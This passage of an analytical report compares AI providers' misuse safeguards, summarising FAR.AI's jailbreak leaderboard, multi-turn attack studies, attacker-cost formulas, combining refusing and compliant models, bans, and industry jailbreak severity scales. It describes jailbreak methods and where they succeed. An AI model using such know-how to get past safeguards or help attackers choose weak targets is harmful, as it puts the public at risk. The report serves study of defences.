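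Sol's API let through almost all the chemical requests, yet no variant worked reliably on them, so the model's own refusals or later checks, rather than early blocking, must have stopped them. xAI's progress was uneven across domains. The expert-built variants included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better or did worse in the other four domains.

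### How far to trust the numbers

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they measure relative difficulty, not market prices. The figures for Fable 5 and Sol are only lower limits. When none of 1,000 random variants works, up to about 0.3% of such variants could still work, at 95% confidence (−ln 0.05 / 1,000 ≈ 0.003). Finding a working variant at that rate would cost about $14,200, which is the lower limit.

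*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the gap between models as more than a hundredfold. That figure holds for the average costs in the results table. The researchers' second estimate discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and adds the cost of confirming that one works reliably. It gives a median across the five domains of $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, or gaps of at least 87-fold and 36-fold. For Grok in cyber, the two estimates are $24 and $206. The order of the models stayed the same whichever assumptions the researchers varied.

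An AI model graded the answers, and five FAR.AI staff members labelled 600 of them to check its accuracy. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates apply evenly, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time for the grader to score it at 75%. Grok and Gemini therefore probably had more universal jailbreaks than the researchers counted.

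The biology results are the most doubtful, because the grader missed a third of the successful jailbreaks there. Even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average, below the threshold. The grader could recognise biology jailbreaks, as it did for Grok 4.3, but the clean results in biology deserve less confidence than those in cyber, where it missed 11% of successes. Grading errors probably did not hide many successes against the two strongest developers. Staff reviewed 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

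The larger limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers. They cost too much to run on this scale, but the researchers say such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The test therefore cannot rank Fable 5 against Sol or show that either would withstand a patient attacker. Before Fable 5's release, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single cyber questions in only a few hours, though Anthropic has since tightened that classifier.

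All 360 requests were harmful, so a provider could get a perfect result by blocking every question about chemistry. Fable 5's classifiers had an unusually wide safety margin in July, which meant they also blocked some harmless requests from users. FAR.AI did not measure these false positives. A fairer comparison would pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and report both error rates.

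Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker much. But the researchers counted only answers with specific, actionable detail, and the gap between 249 universal jailbreaks and none is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

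According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its tests of GPT-5 and a benchmark on harmful persuasion led OpenAI and Google, both of which it ranks, to make fixes. Both companies may therefore have already repaired weaknesses that FAR.AI tends to look for, though Google still did badly.

Google's earlier fixes apparently did not last. In February 2026, FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reported that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to argue for harmful acts, reversing the improvement in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted such persuasion less than 10% of the time.

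FAR.AI has turned its attacks into a proposed minimum standard and promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear.

### Other testers, other rankings

Cisco, which sells security products, tested some of what FAR.AI omitted. It compared single harmful prompts with attacks that continued over several turns, on 15 closed models from five developers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives the main results:

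| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | — | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | "Relatively high" | About 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI again did better than Google and xAI, but Amazon's small model resisted persistent attackers best. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), attacks on one Amazon model succeeded almost 35 percentage points less often over several turns than with single prompts. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt scores would have ranked these models wrongly.

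A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, so customers who turn reasoning down may get weaker protection than FAR.AI's results suggest.

FAR.AI did not test Meta or DeepSeek, but older figures in the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) include both. On HarmBench, a test of how well models refuse harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 0.47 and Grok 4 0.40. On a simpler set of safety questions, all six scored at least 0.92. Grok 4's overall average in Stanford's benchmark, which also covers areas such as social bias, is 0.84 despite its low HarmBench score.

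Later results for xAI are hard to interpret. F5 Labs, part of a security company, publishes a monthly index in which a higher score means better security. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* ranked Grok 4.5 last in August 2026 with 45.20, while Fable 5 scored 98.01. Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.7, later scored 93.31, the third-highest score in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. xAI may have improved its safeguards a great deal, but the 48-point rise between the two models is weak evidence of this, because the score of one older model, Grok 4.3, rose 54 points in a month, from 16.25 in July (F5 Labs, 2026) to 70.28 in August.

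The newest comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure. Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an AI system reads. Resisting these attacks protects users from outsiders. FAR.AI tested how well safeguards stop users from harming other people, so Google can lead on prompt injection and still trail in FAR.AI's tests.

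### Bans, identity checks and quotas

Jailbreak tests measure whether a model gives a harmful answer, not what happens to the account afterwards. At the rate FAR.AI found for Grok, an attacker would try about 16 random variants before reaching a universal jailbreak. Testing each variant with eight requests per domain, then confirming the result with about 100 more, would take roughly 700 openly dangerous requests. A provider should notice such an account long before then if it reviews its logs, but may never notice it otherwise.

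The test therefore probably understates the protection at companies with active monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish the most about their bans, already had the best scores, so including account enforcement might widen their lead. Google and xAI may also ban such users, but this wouldn't show up in the jailbreak counts. A ban is less effective once someone has found a jailbreak, because they can use it from a new account or share it with others.

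Identity checks would make the attack harder, which the $14,200 figure doesn't reflect. An attacker using OpenAI's API may first need a verified organisation, and would risk losing it. Rate limits would hardly matter for so few requests.

Testers could measure these safeguards by opening ordinary accounts, sending a fixed series of harmful requests and recording when the provider intervened. They would need the provider's consent or a legal exemption, and the staff who review accounts would have to be unaware of the test.

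### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute assesses safety much more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, shortly before Fable 5's release. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

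The index matches FAR.AI's findings on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but it places Google close behind OpenAI. Google and OpenAI both got a C in "Current Harms", the area closest to deployment safeguards, although FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for one company's model and none for the other's.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the index counts. That area combines safety benchmarks with watermarking, privacy, military work and a company's record of serious incidents. Reviewers credited Google's watermarks and marked both companies down over lawsuits about users' suicides. They gave xAI a failing grade partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. FAR.AI did not test for that kind of misuse. Each reviewer decides how to weigh the indicators, so the same evidence could support rather different grades.

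The index is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can jailbreak a particular model, but it is more useful for judging whether a company is likely to maintain its safeguards. It is also not fully independent of the earlier rankings, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks and drew on Stein-Perlman's scorecard for technical research. Agreement between these sources is thus weaker evidence than agreement between separate tests.

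### The same model on different clouds

Several companies often sell the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model is available through OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Its trained refusals should be the same everywhere, but classifiers, quotas and account checks depend on who runs them.

Cloud hosts already do some of the monitoring. Microsoft does this for OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon and Google do it under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. These arrangements do not settle who runs the real-time classifiers or who sets their thresholds.

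Account history is the safeguard most likely to be lost when one company hosts another's model. Astra refuses more cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. For this to work on another company's cloud, the host would have to supply a similar assessment or give OpenAI enough information to make one. Someone Anthropic has banned may look like an ordinary new customer to Amazon. A person with accounts at three hosts would also get three quotas if each host sets its own.

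The UK AI Security Institute warns that some ways of accessing a model, such as fine-tuning services or interfaces without certain safeguards, may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Timm and colleagues used only the developers' own APIs, so their results for Fable 5 and Sol may not apply to the same models on Bedrock or Azure. Testers could partly check this with little effort by sending the same 360 plain requests to every host and comparing how many each blocked before the model answered.

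Hosts matter even more for open-weight models, because they alone decide which safeguards to add. F5 Labs gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58 in July, although it scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability. A host that added no safeguards would therefore be offering a highly capable model with weak defences.

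## What unequal safeguards do to the overall risk of misuse

People can try another provider when one refuses or bans them, so the harm that strong safeguards prevent depends partly on what other companies offer. FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest models an attacker can reach. This dependence is much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others.

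### The cheapest way in

For a given task, let *bᵢ* be what it costs an attacker to get past the safeguards of model *i*, and *sᵢ* what it costs to switch to that model from the one they use now. The attacker's cost is then

*C* = min (*bᵢ* + *sᵢ*),

where the minimum covers every model able to do the task. Cost should really include time and the risk of arrest as well as money, but FAR.AI's dollar estimates are enough for an illustration. Suppose that all four models it tested can do the task, and ignore switching costs for now.

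| Change to the safeguards | Cheapest model for the attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol become ten times harder to jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Grok 4.5 becomes as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both become as hard as Fable 5 | Any of the four | Over $14,200 |

Improving the weakest model's safeguards raises the cost of misuse here almost fivefold, from $58 to $278, while improving the two best-defended models doesn't change it. But hardly anyone willing to spend $58 on a serious crime would give up at $278, so both xAI and Google would have to improve their safeguards to deter misuse effectively.

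Only large switching costs keep an attacker from moving to a provider whose model is cheaper to misuse. An attacker who already uses Gemini saves money by moving to Grok if the move costs less than $220. Opening an ordinary account costs far less than that, though a provider can raise the cost by checking identities.

If only Fable 5 can do the task, its safeguards alone determine the cost, which is over $14,200. If xAI then released a model that could also do the task but was no harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5, the cost would fall to $58, even though Fable 5 had not changed.

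The $58 is the cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of FAR.AI's five domains, not in all of them. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so the test gives no evidence that jailbreaking them is cheap in that domain. All these figures are costs for the first person to find a jailbreak, and if that person publishes it, others can use it for almost nothing until the provider fixes the flaw.

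### A safety case with one provider in it

A low cost matters only if it leads more people to cause harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* offers a way to estimate this for a hypothetical developer. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

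where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the average damage if one succeeds. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with its assistant on the market and again without it. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below a limit the developer has set.

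Safeguards reduce uplift by wasting the attacker's time. Suppose that a user of an unguarded model makes *Q* harmful requests a week, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks, and that getting the same requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) weeks more. If *u* is the chance of success with the unguarded model and *g* the chance with the guarded one, then

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*).

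During the tests that estimate *E*, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, because real bans would interrupt their work. A second team measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

The paper's equations include only one assistant, so a banned user can either return or carry on without AI. With several providers, the user can also switch to another one. A ban then delays the attacker by the time needed to return or to switch, whichever is shorter. If returning to one company takes three weeks, but a rival with an equally suitable model opens accounts in ten minutes, the ban delays the attacker by about ten minutes.

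A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people start a harmful project each year, and half of those remaining give up every ten weeks. The project takes 50 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unguarded assistant. One company's safeguards add 20 weeks to the assisted time, but switching to a rival and getting past its weak safeguards adds only two.

| Situation | Weeks needed | People who finish |
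|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 50 | 3 |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 25 |
| Well-guarded assistant, no rival | 40 | 6 |
| Well-guarded assistant and a weakly guarded rival | 22 | 22 |

The company's safeguards stop 19 of the 25 people when judged alone, but only three once everyone can switch to another model. The company's test results would be the same in both cases because its testers attack only its own model.

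Switching to another provider's model also weakens the argument about response times. The paper simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With its example settings, risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit because novices' projects are slow, so a developer that responds within a month is fast enough. But if the same jailbreak works on the model of a rival that responds more slowly, people can finish their projects there after the first developer fixes its safeguards.

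The paper describes its approach as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and says the argument is hard to make for threats that need only a few requests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that researchers still need a better way to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

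### Evidence that attackers use several models

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the groups it disrupted increasingly appeared to use more than one AI model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their plans with other models. For example, the holders of several Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that one group it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently exposed.

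Amazon's analysts also described a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

These groups may have used several models because each was best for a different job, not because one had refused a request. But they already had access to alternatives, so switching after a refusal would have taken almost no effort.

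In fewer cases, an operation continued after a provider intervened. A Chinese influence operator asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The operator later had ChatGPT edit status reports, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. OpenAI could not establish whether another model or the staff wrote the plan, but an organisation of that size could easily have done it either way.

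In a second case, someone used Claude in connection with a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards across a country's three mobile operators. The system also ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The users in both cases had considerable resources, so neither case shows what a lone novice does after a refusal.

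### Combining models that are safe on their own

An attacker can sometimes combine two models to do a harmful task that neither would or could do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by pairing a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually accepted them. In one experiment, each of 300 tasks called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while Opus alone never succeeded and Llama alone managed about 3% at best. Opus did only harmless work, so the researchers did not need to jailbreak it.

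This pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%. The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge success and Claude to write the tasks. The exact percentages are out of date because all these models date from 2023 and 2024. Open-weight models have since improved greatly at programming, so an attacker today might not need a second model for the same tasks.

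The experiment still shows a limit of the weakest-link formula. Even if only the most capable model can do a whole task, the task may contain difficult but harmless parts that this model has no reason to refuse, so its safeguards alone no longer determine whether the misuse succeeds. Companies had apparently not planned for this by early 2026. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on attacks on a company's own models and on theft of their weights, and don't mention harmful combinations of models. Monitoring an account could help if the harmless requests form a pattern that suggests misuse, but the harmful part of the work may happen where the provider cannot see it.

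### How long the best safeguards can matter

For tasks that only the newest closed models can do, safeguards delay misuse until a less protected model can do them too. The delay ends at the latest when an open-weight model can do them, because anyone can run that model without the developer's classifiers and account checks.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones has shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that open-weight models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's 2026 estimate is about four months overall. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months.

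If a closed model first performs some kind of cyberattack in January, an open-weight model may do so between May and August. After that, the closed model's safeguards do little to stop anyone who can run the open one. Safeguards on closed models therefore mainly limit misuse of the newest abilities, which open-weight models don't have yet. Four months is long enough to repair many known software flaws if defenders get access to the new model early and use it, but it is short compared with the time needed to build up defences against a pandemic.

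The actual delay can be shorter or longer. A weakly guarded hosted model may catch up before any open-weight model does. Distillation could also shorten the lag if rivals copy closed models as successfully as Anthropic fears. But a lag measured on general tests may understate the delay in a dangerous domain, especially if the open model's developer has removed the relevant training data. Large models also need expensive hardware. Attackers can rent it or use a hosting service, but the service may screen requests or keep logs.

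*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that restricting individual deployments does little to prevent misuse once capabilities have spread. The paper predicts that attackers will profit even if most attempts fail, because AI agents can try thousands of targets cheaply. This is a good reason not to rely on access controls permanently, but a weaker argument against using them in the months before the capability spreads, when defenders have the most to gain.

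### How the weakest model becomes everyone's baseline

The framework clauses based on marginal risk use the weakest-link argument to permit weaker safeguards. In the invented example, with the weakly guarded rival on the market, about 22 people finish their projects whether or not the careful company offers its model, so the company's uplift is about zero. If it removed all its safeguards, 25 people would finish, so its uplift would be only three. A company that tolerated an uplift of up to five a year could therefore justify having no safeguards. The rival could then point out that 25 people would finish without its model too.

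A company might also have a rival with equally weak safeguards. Withdrawing either model alone changes nothing, because attackers would use the other, so each company can truthfully report an uplift of zero. Withdrawing both would cut the number of people who finish from 22 to 3, but neither company's figure includes that reduction.

Anthropic already applies the same reasoning to individual requests. For example, it classifies searches for software flaws by what other models can find. Such comparisons can prevent pointless blocking. Stein-Perlman considers misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, partly because he accepts marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, as the standard. But if several companies use this standard, the model with the weakest safeguards determines what all of them may allow.

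Open weights make the lower baseline permanent, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. A rival that hosts its model can still tighten its safeguards and raise the baseline again. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. Publishing it then changes the comparison for everyone else.

### Misusers who stay where they are

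Many attackers apparently don't seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, although the weakest-link argument assumes that they know which one it is and will use it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal operations relied on Claude Code for campaigns lasting weeks, even though Claude models did comparatively well in jailbreak tests. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates who worked through stolen Claude keys also kept using Claude. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, she went on using ChatGPT through a second account.

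People may stay with one model out of habit, because their software is built around it, or because it is better. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen API keys for several providers' models from an AI vendor. The criminal then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all without success. The criminal probably would not have gone to this trouble if the models already available had seemed good enough. For people who want the best model, its safeguards matter even when weaker models are easy to reach.

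The same report says that, apart from one distillation case, all the misuse it describes involved Anthropic's older and smaller models rather than Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's safeguards may have kept attackers from using the newer models, but the reason may also be that Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months of the period covered. If safeguards were the reason, some attackers may have chosen a less protected model from the same company. The formula therefore has to count each model separately, even when several come from one company.

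In the invented example, suppose half the people would switch. About 14 would finish, so the careful company's safeguards would stop 11 of the 25. That is fewer than the 19 it would claim when judged alone, but more than three. The value of one company's safeguards therefore depends heavily on how many people switch, which nobody has measured.

Attackers who switch between providers still risk detection. FAR.AI describes a race between an attacker who tries one model after another and security staff who may notice the attempts. If each provider has an independent 20% chance of detecting the attacker, someone who tries three has a 49% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.8³). Detection helps most if the provider does more than close one account.

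### Different defences or the same ones

If every provider used the same classifier, one new jailbreak could work against all of them. Using different defences across providers avoids this, as using different layers of defence does within one company. Timm and colleagues found that some jailbreak techniques helped against both Grok and Gemini in most domains, while the effect of others varied a good deal by model and domain, so the two companies' weaknesses overlap only partly.

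Variety in defences can help an attacker who can use any of several models, though. Suppose that four providers each have one model, and that any given defence has a 10% chance of failing in a given month. If all four providers use the same defence, there is a 10% chance that it fails and exposes all four models. If they use different defences that fail independently, the chance that all four models are exposed falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

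The case for varied defences is strongest for tasks that only one or two models can do. If providers used identical defences, an attacker could find a jailbreak on a weaker model whose provider rarely checks its logs, then use it on the strongest model. Different defences make that less likely to work. They also leave legitimate customers with other models to use when one provider has to suspend its service for repairs.

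Providers can reach the same level of protection with different designs. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard mainly specifies which attacks a model should resist. Requiring a particular classifier would make compliance easier to check, but it would give providers' safeguards the same weaknesses.

### When stricter rules send people to open models

Uniformly strict safeguards could also drive people away from hosted models. Suppose an open-weight model can do the task and setting one up without safeguards costs a hypothetical $500. Under the formula, if all four companies raised their jailbreak costs above $14,200, the attacker's cost would rise from $58 to only $500. The attacker's activity would also no longer appear in any provider's logs. OpenAI learned of the campaign against Japan's prime minister only because the operator kept using ChatGPT for other work.

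Legitimate users also leave hosted models, as Hugging Face's staff did when those models refused to help them investigate the July attack. Running an open model on their own computers also kept the evidence away from outside providers, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Hugging Face still recommended keeping providers' safeguards and having a vetted open model ready for work that hosted models reject.

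It is unclear how many misusers would switch to running open models themselves. Running a large model takes skill and money, which organised groups have and many novices lack. Making all hosted models equally strict might therefore push organised groups to open models while stopping many novices, which could still be worthwhile for biological misuse. It looks worse for cybersecurity, because the restrictions would hinder defenders more and capable attackers could switch most easily.

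### Observations that would settle the matter

The available evidence supports the weakest-link argument best where well-organised groups are doing things that many models can do, and the opposing case best where people lack skill or persistence or where the task needs the newest models. But almost all of this evidence comes from individual companies' case studies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring.

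The most useful missing figure is the share of banned users who continue the same activity with another provider. Two companies could estimate it by comparing the accounts they had closed for serious misuse, if privacy law allowed. Evidence that many users switched soon after being banned would support the weakest-link argument. If most banned users stopped, each company's safeguards would be worth strengthening even if its rivals did nothing.

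Sudden changes at one provider would also help show whether misuse moves elsewhere. Anthropic made Fable 5's cyber classifier stricter in July 2026. If attackers had been relying on Fable 5 and then moved, competitors with similar models should have seen more cyber misuse in the following weeks, after allowing for changes in how closely they monitored for it. Investigators of actual break-ins can add evidence from outside the AI companies by recording which models the attackers' software called. A growing share of open-weight models would suggest that stricter safeguards on hosted models were pushing misuse to models that AI companies can't monitor.

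None of this would show whether the people who switched could still do as much harm. Researchers could test that by giving two groups of novices the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous project. One group would use only weakly guarded models, and the other would use the best model without safeguards. If both groups did equally well, the best model's safeguards would provide very little protection on that task. To find out whether delay helps, researchers would also have to measure how many of the flaws that a new closed model finds are fixed by defenders before an open-weight model can find them too.

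## March 2025 to November 2026: shared tests, severity ratings and information exchange

Large developers have agreed to warn each other about jailbreaks, though OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have compared the accounts they have banned. In 2026 the developers began working on a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Outside groups have built tests that apply the same attacks to every company's models.

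### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or attempts to plant harmful material in training data. The second is threats, which covers possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as signs that models can help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary. The agreement focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, so ordinary fraud and abusive imagery appear to fall outside it.

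Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to July 2026, shows no later additions. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers therefore seem not to be members, although FAR.AI found xAI's Grok the easiest of four leading models to jailbreak. In February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try exchanging information with other frontier developers, but it did not name any.

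The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published that month, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them strengthen their systems. It does not include the number of warnings members sent or how many led to a repair. In June, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), referred Congress to the same update for details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often members exchange jailbreaks.

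Members have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity. These may do more than the warnings to make safeguards consistent across companies. A warning helps a company close one gap, while testing classifiers on the same borderline questions lets companies see where their safeguards differ.

### Could companies share their banned accounts?

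The agreement covers information about "potential threat actors", which could include some banned users. But the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. That definition would cover someone who used a jailbreak to plan a cyberattack, but it might not cover a scammer whose requests the model answered without one. The Forum has not reported any exchange of banned users' identities.

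Competition law can allow such an exchange. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The greater legal risk is that competitors will respond to a warning by agreeing that none of them will serve a particular customer. A court may treat that agreement as an illegal boycott, especially if the customer is a rival AI developer accused of distillation. It is safer for each company to investigate the warning and make its own decision. The Forum says its system ensures antitrust compliance but does not explain how.

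A 2015 US law gives companies further protection when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, provided they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in late 2025, then restored it temporarily. The law probably doesn't cover a jailbreak used to get advice on pathogens, because it concerns attacks on computer systems.

Privacy law makes it easier to share an email address than a conversation. In the EU, both are personal data. A company may share such data without consent for a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, if it shares no more than necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences, which could include a note that someone was banned for hacking. In the United States, the ruling in the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that the federal law on disclosing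 electronic communications may not apply to chatbots.

Technology companies already run a comparable exchange, called Lantern, to combat child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in November 2023 with members including Google, Meta, Discord, Snap and Roblox. Offenders often meet a child on one service and continue the conversation on another, so each company sees only part of the abuse. Members upload signals such as email addresses, usernames and digital fingerprints of known images. Other members treat a signal as a reason to investigate and then apply their own rules. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 accounts and pages.

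AI providers could copy this design, but their signals would be less certain. A digital fingerprint can identify a known illegal image, while a suspicious series of questions about viruses may come from a virologist. If every provider acted on one company's mistake, that virologist could lose access to all the leading models. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing information only about accounts that a person had reviewed and by letting users appeal. Such an exchange would make it harder for banned users to move to a competitor, but it would not stop people who had a second identity or ran an open-weight model.

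### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how urgently to respond to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The following month, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

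- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be trivial to use and still give an experienced hacker nothing new. Capability gain is also lower if the model mixes many useless answers with good ones, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.

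If capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a severe, unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it. One of Anthropic's examples at the top level is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

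Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how time affects the score. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, in December 2021, when it became public, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into systems that nobody knew were vulnerable. The gain from finding it the same way today would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

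This makes the score a better measure of added danger, but an assessor has to know what other tools can do at the time. Testers would also have to try the jailbreak on flaws that only the strongest models can find, not just on easy tasks like those in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

### What the Forum changed

The Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework has four factors, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework, though nobody had confirmed that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write version 1.0.

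| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score (4): expert-level output, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences | Top score (3): attacks similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
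| Weaponisation or deployment | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | 0: an expert has to steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full score: already public | 0: needs great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |
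| Final rating | Five levels, based on the total, which reviewers may raise | Low to critical, with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |

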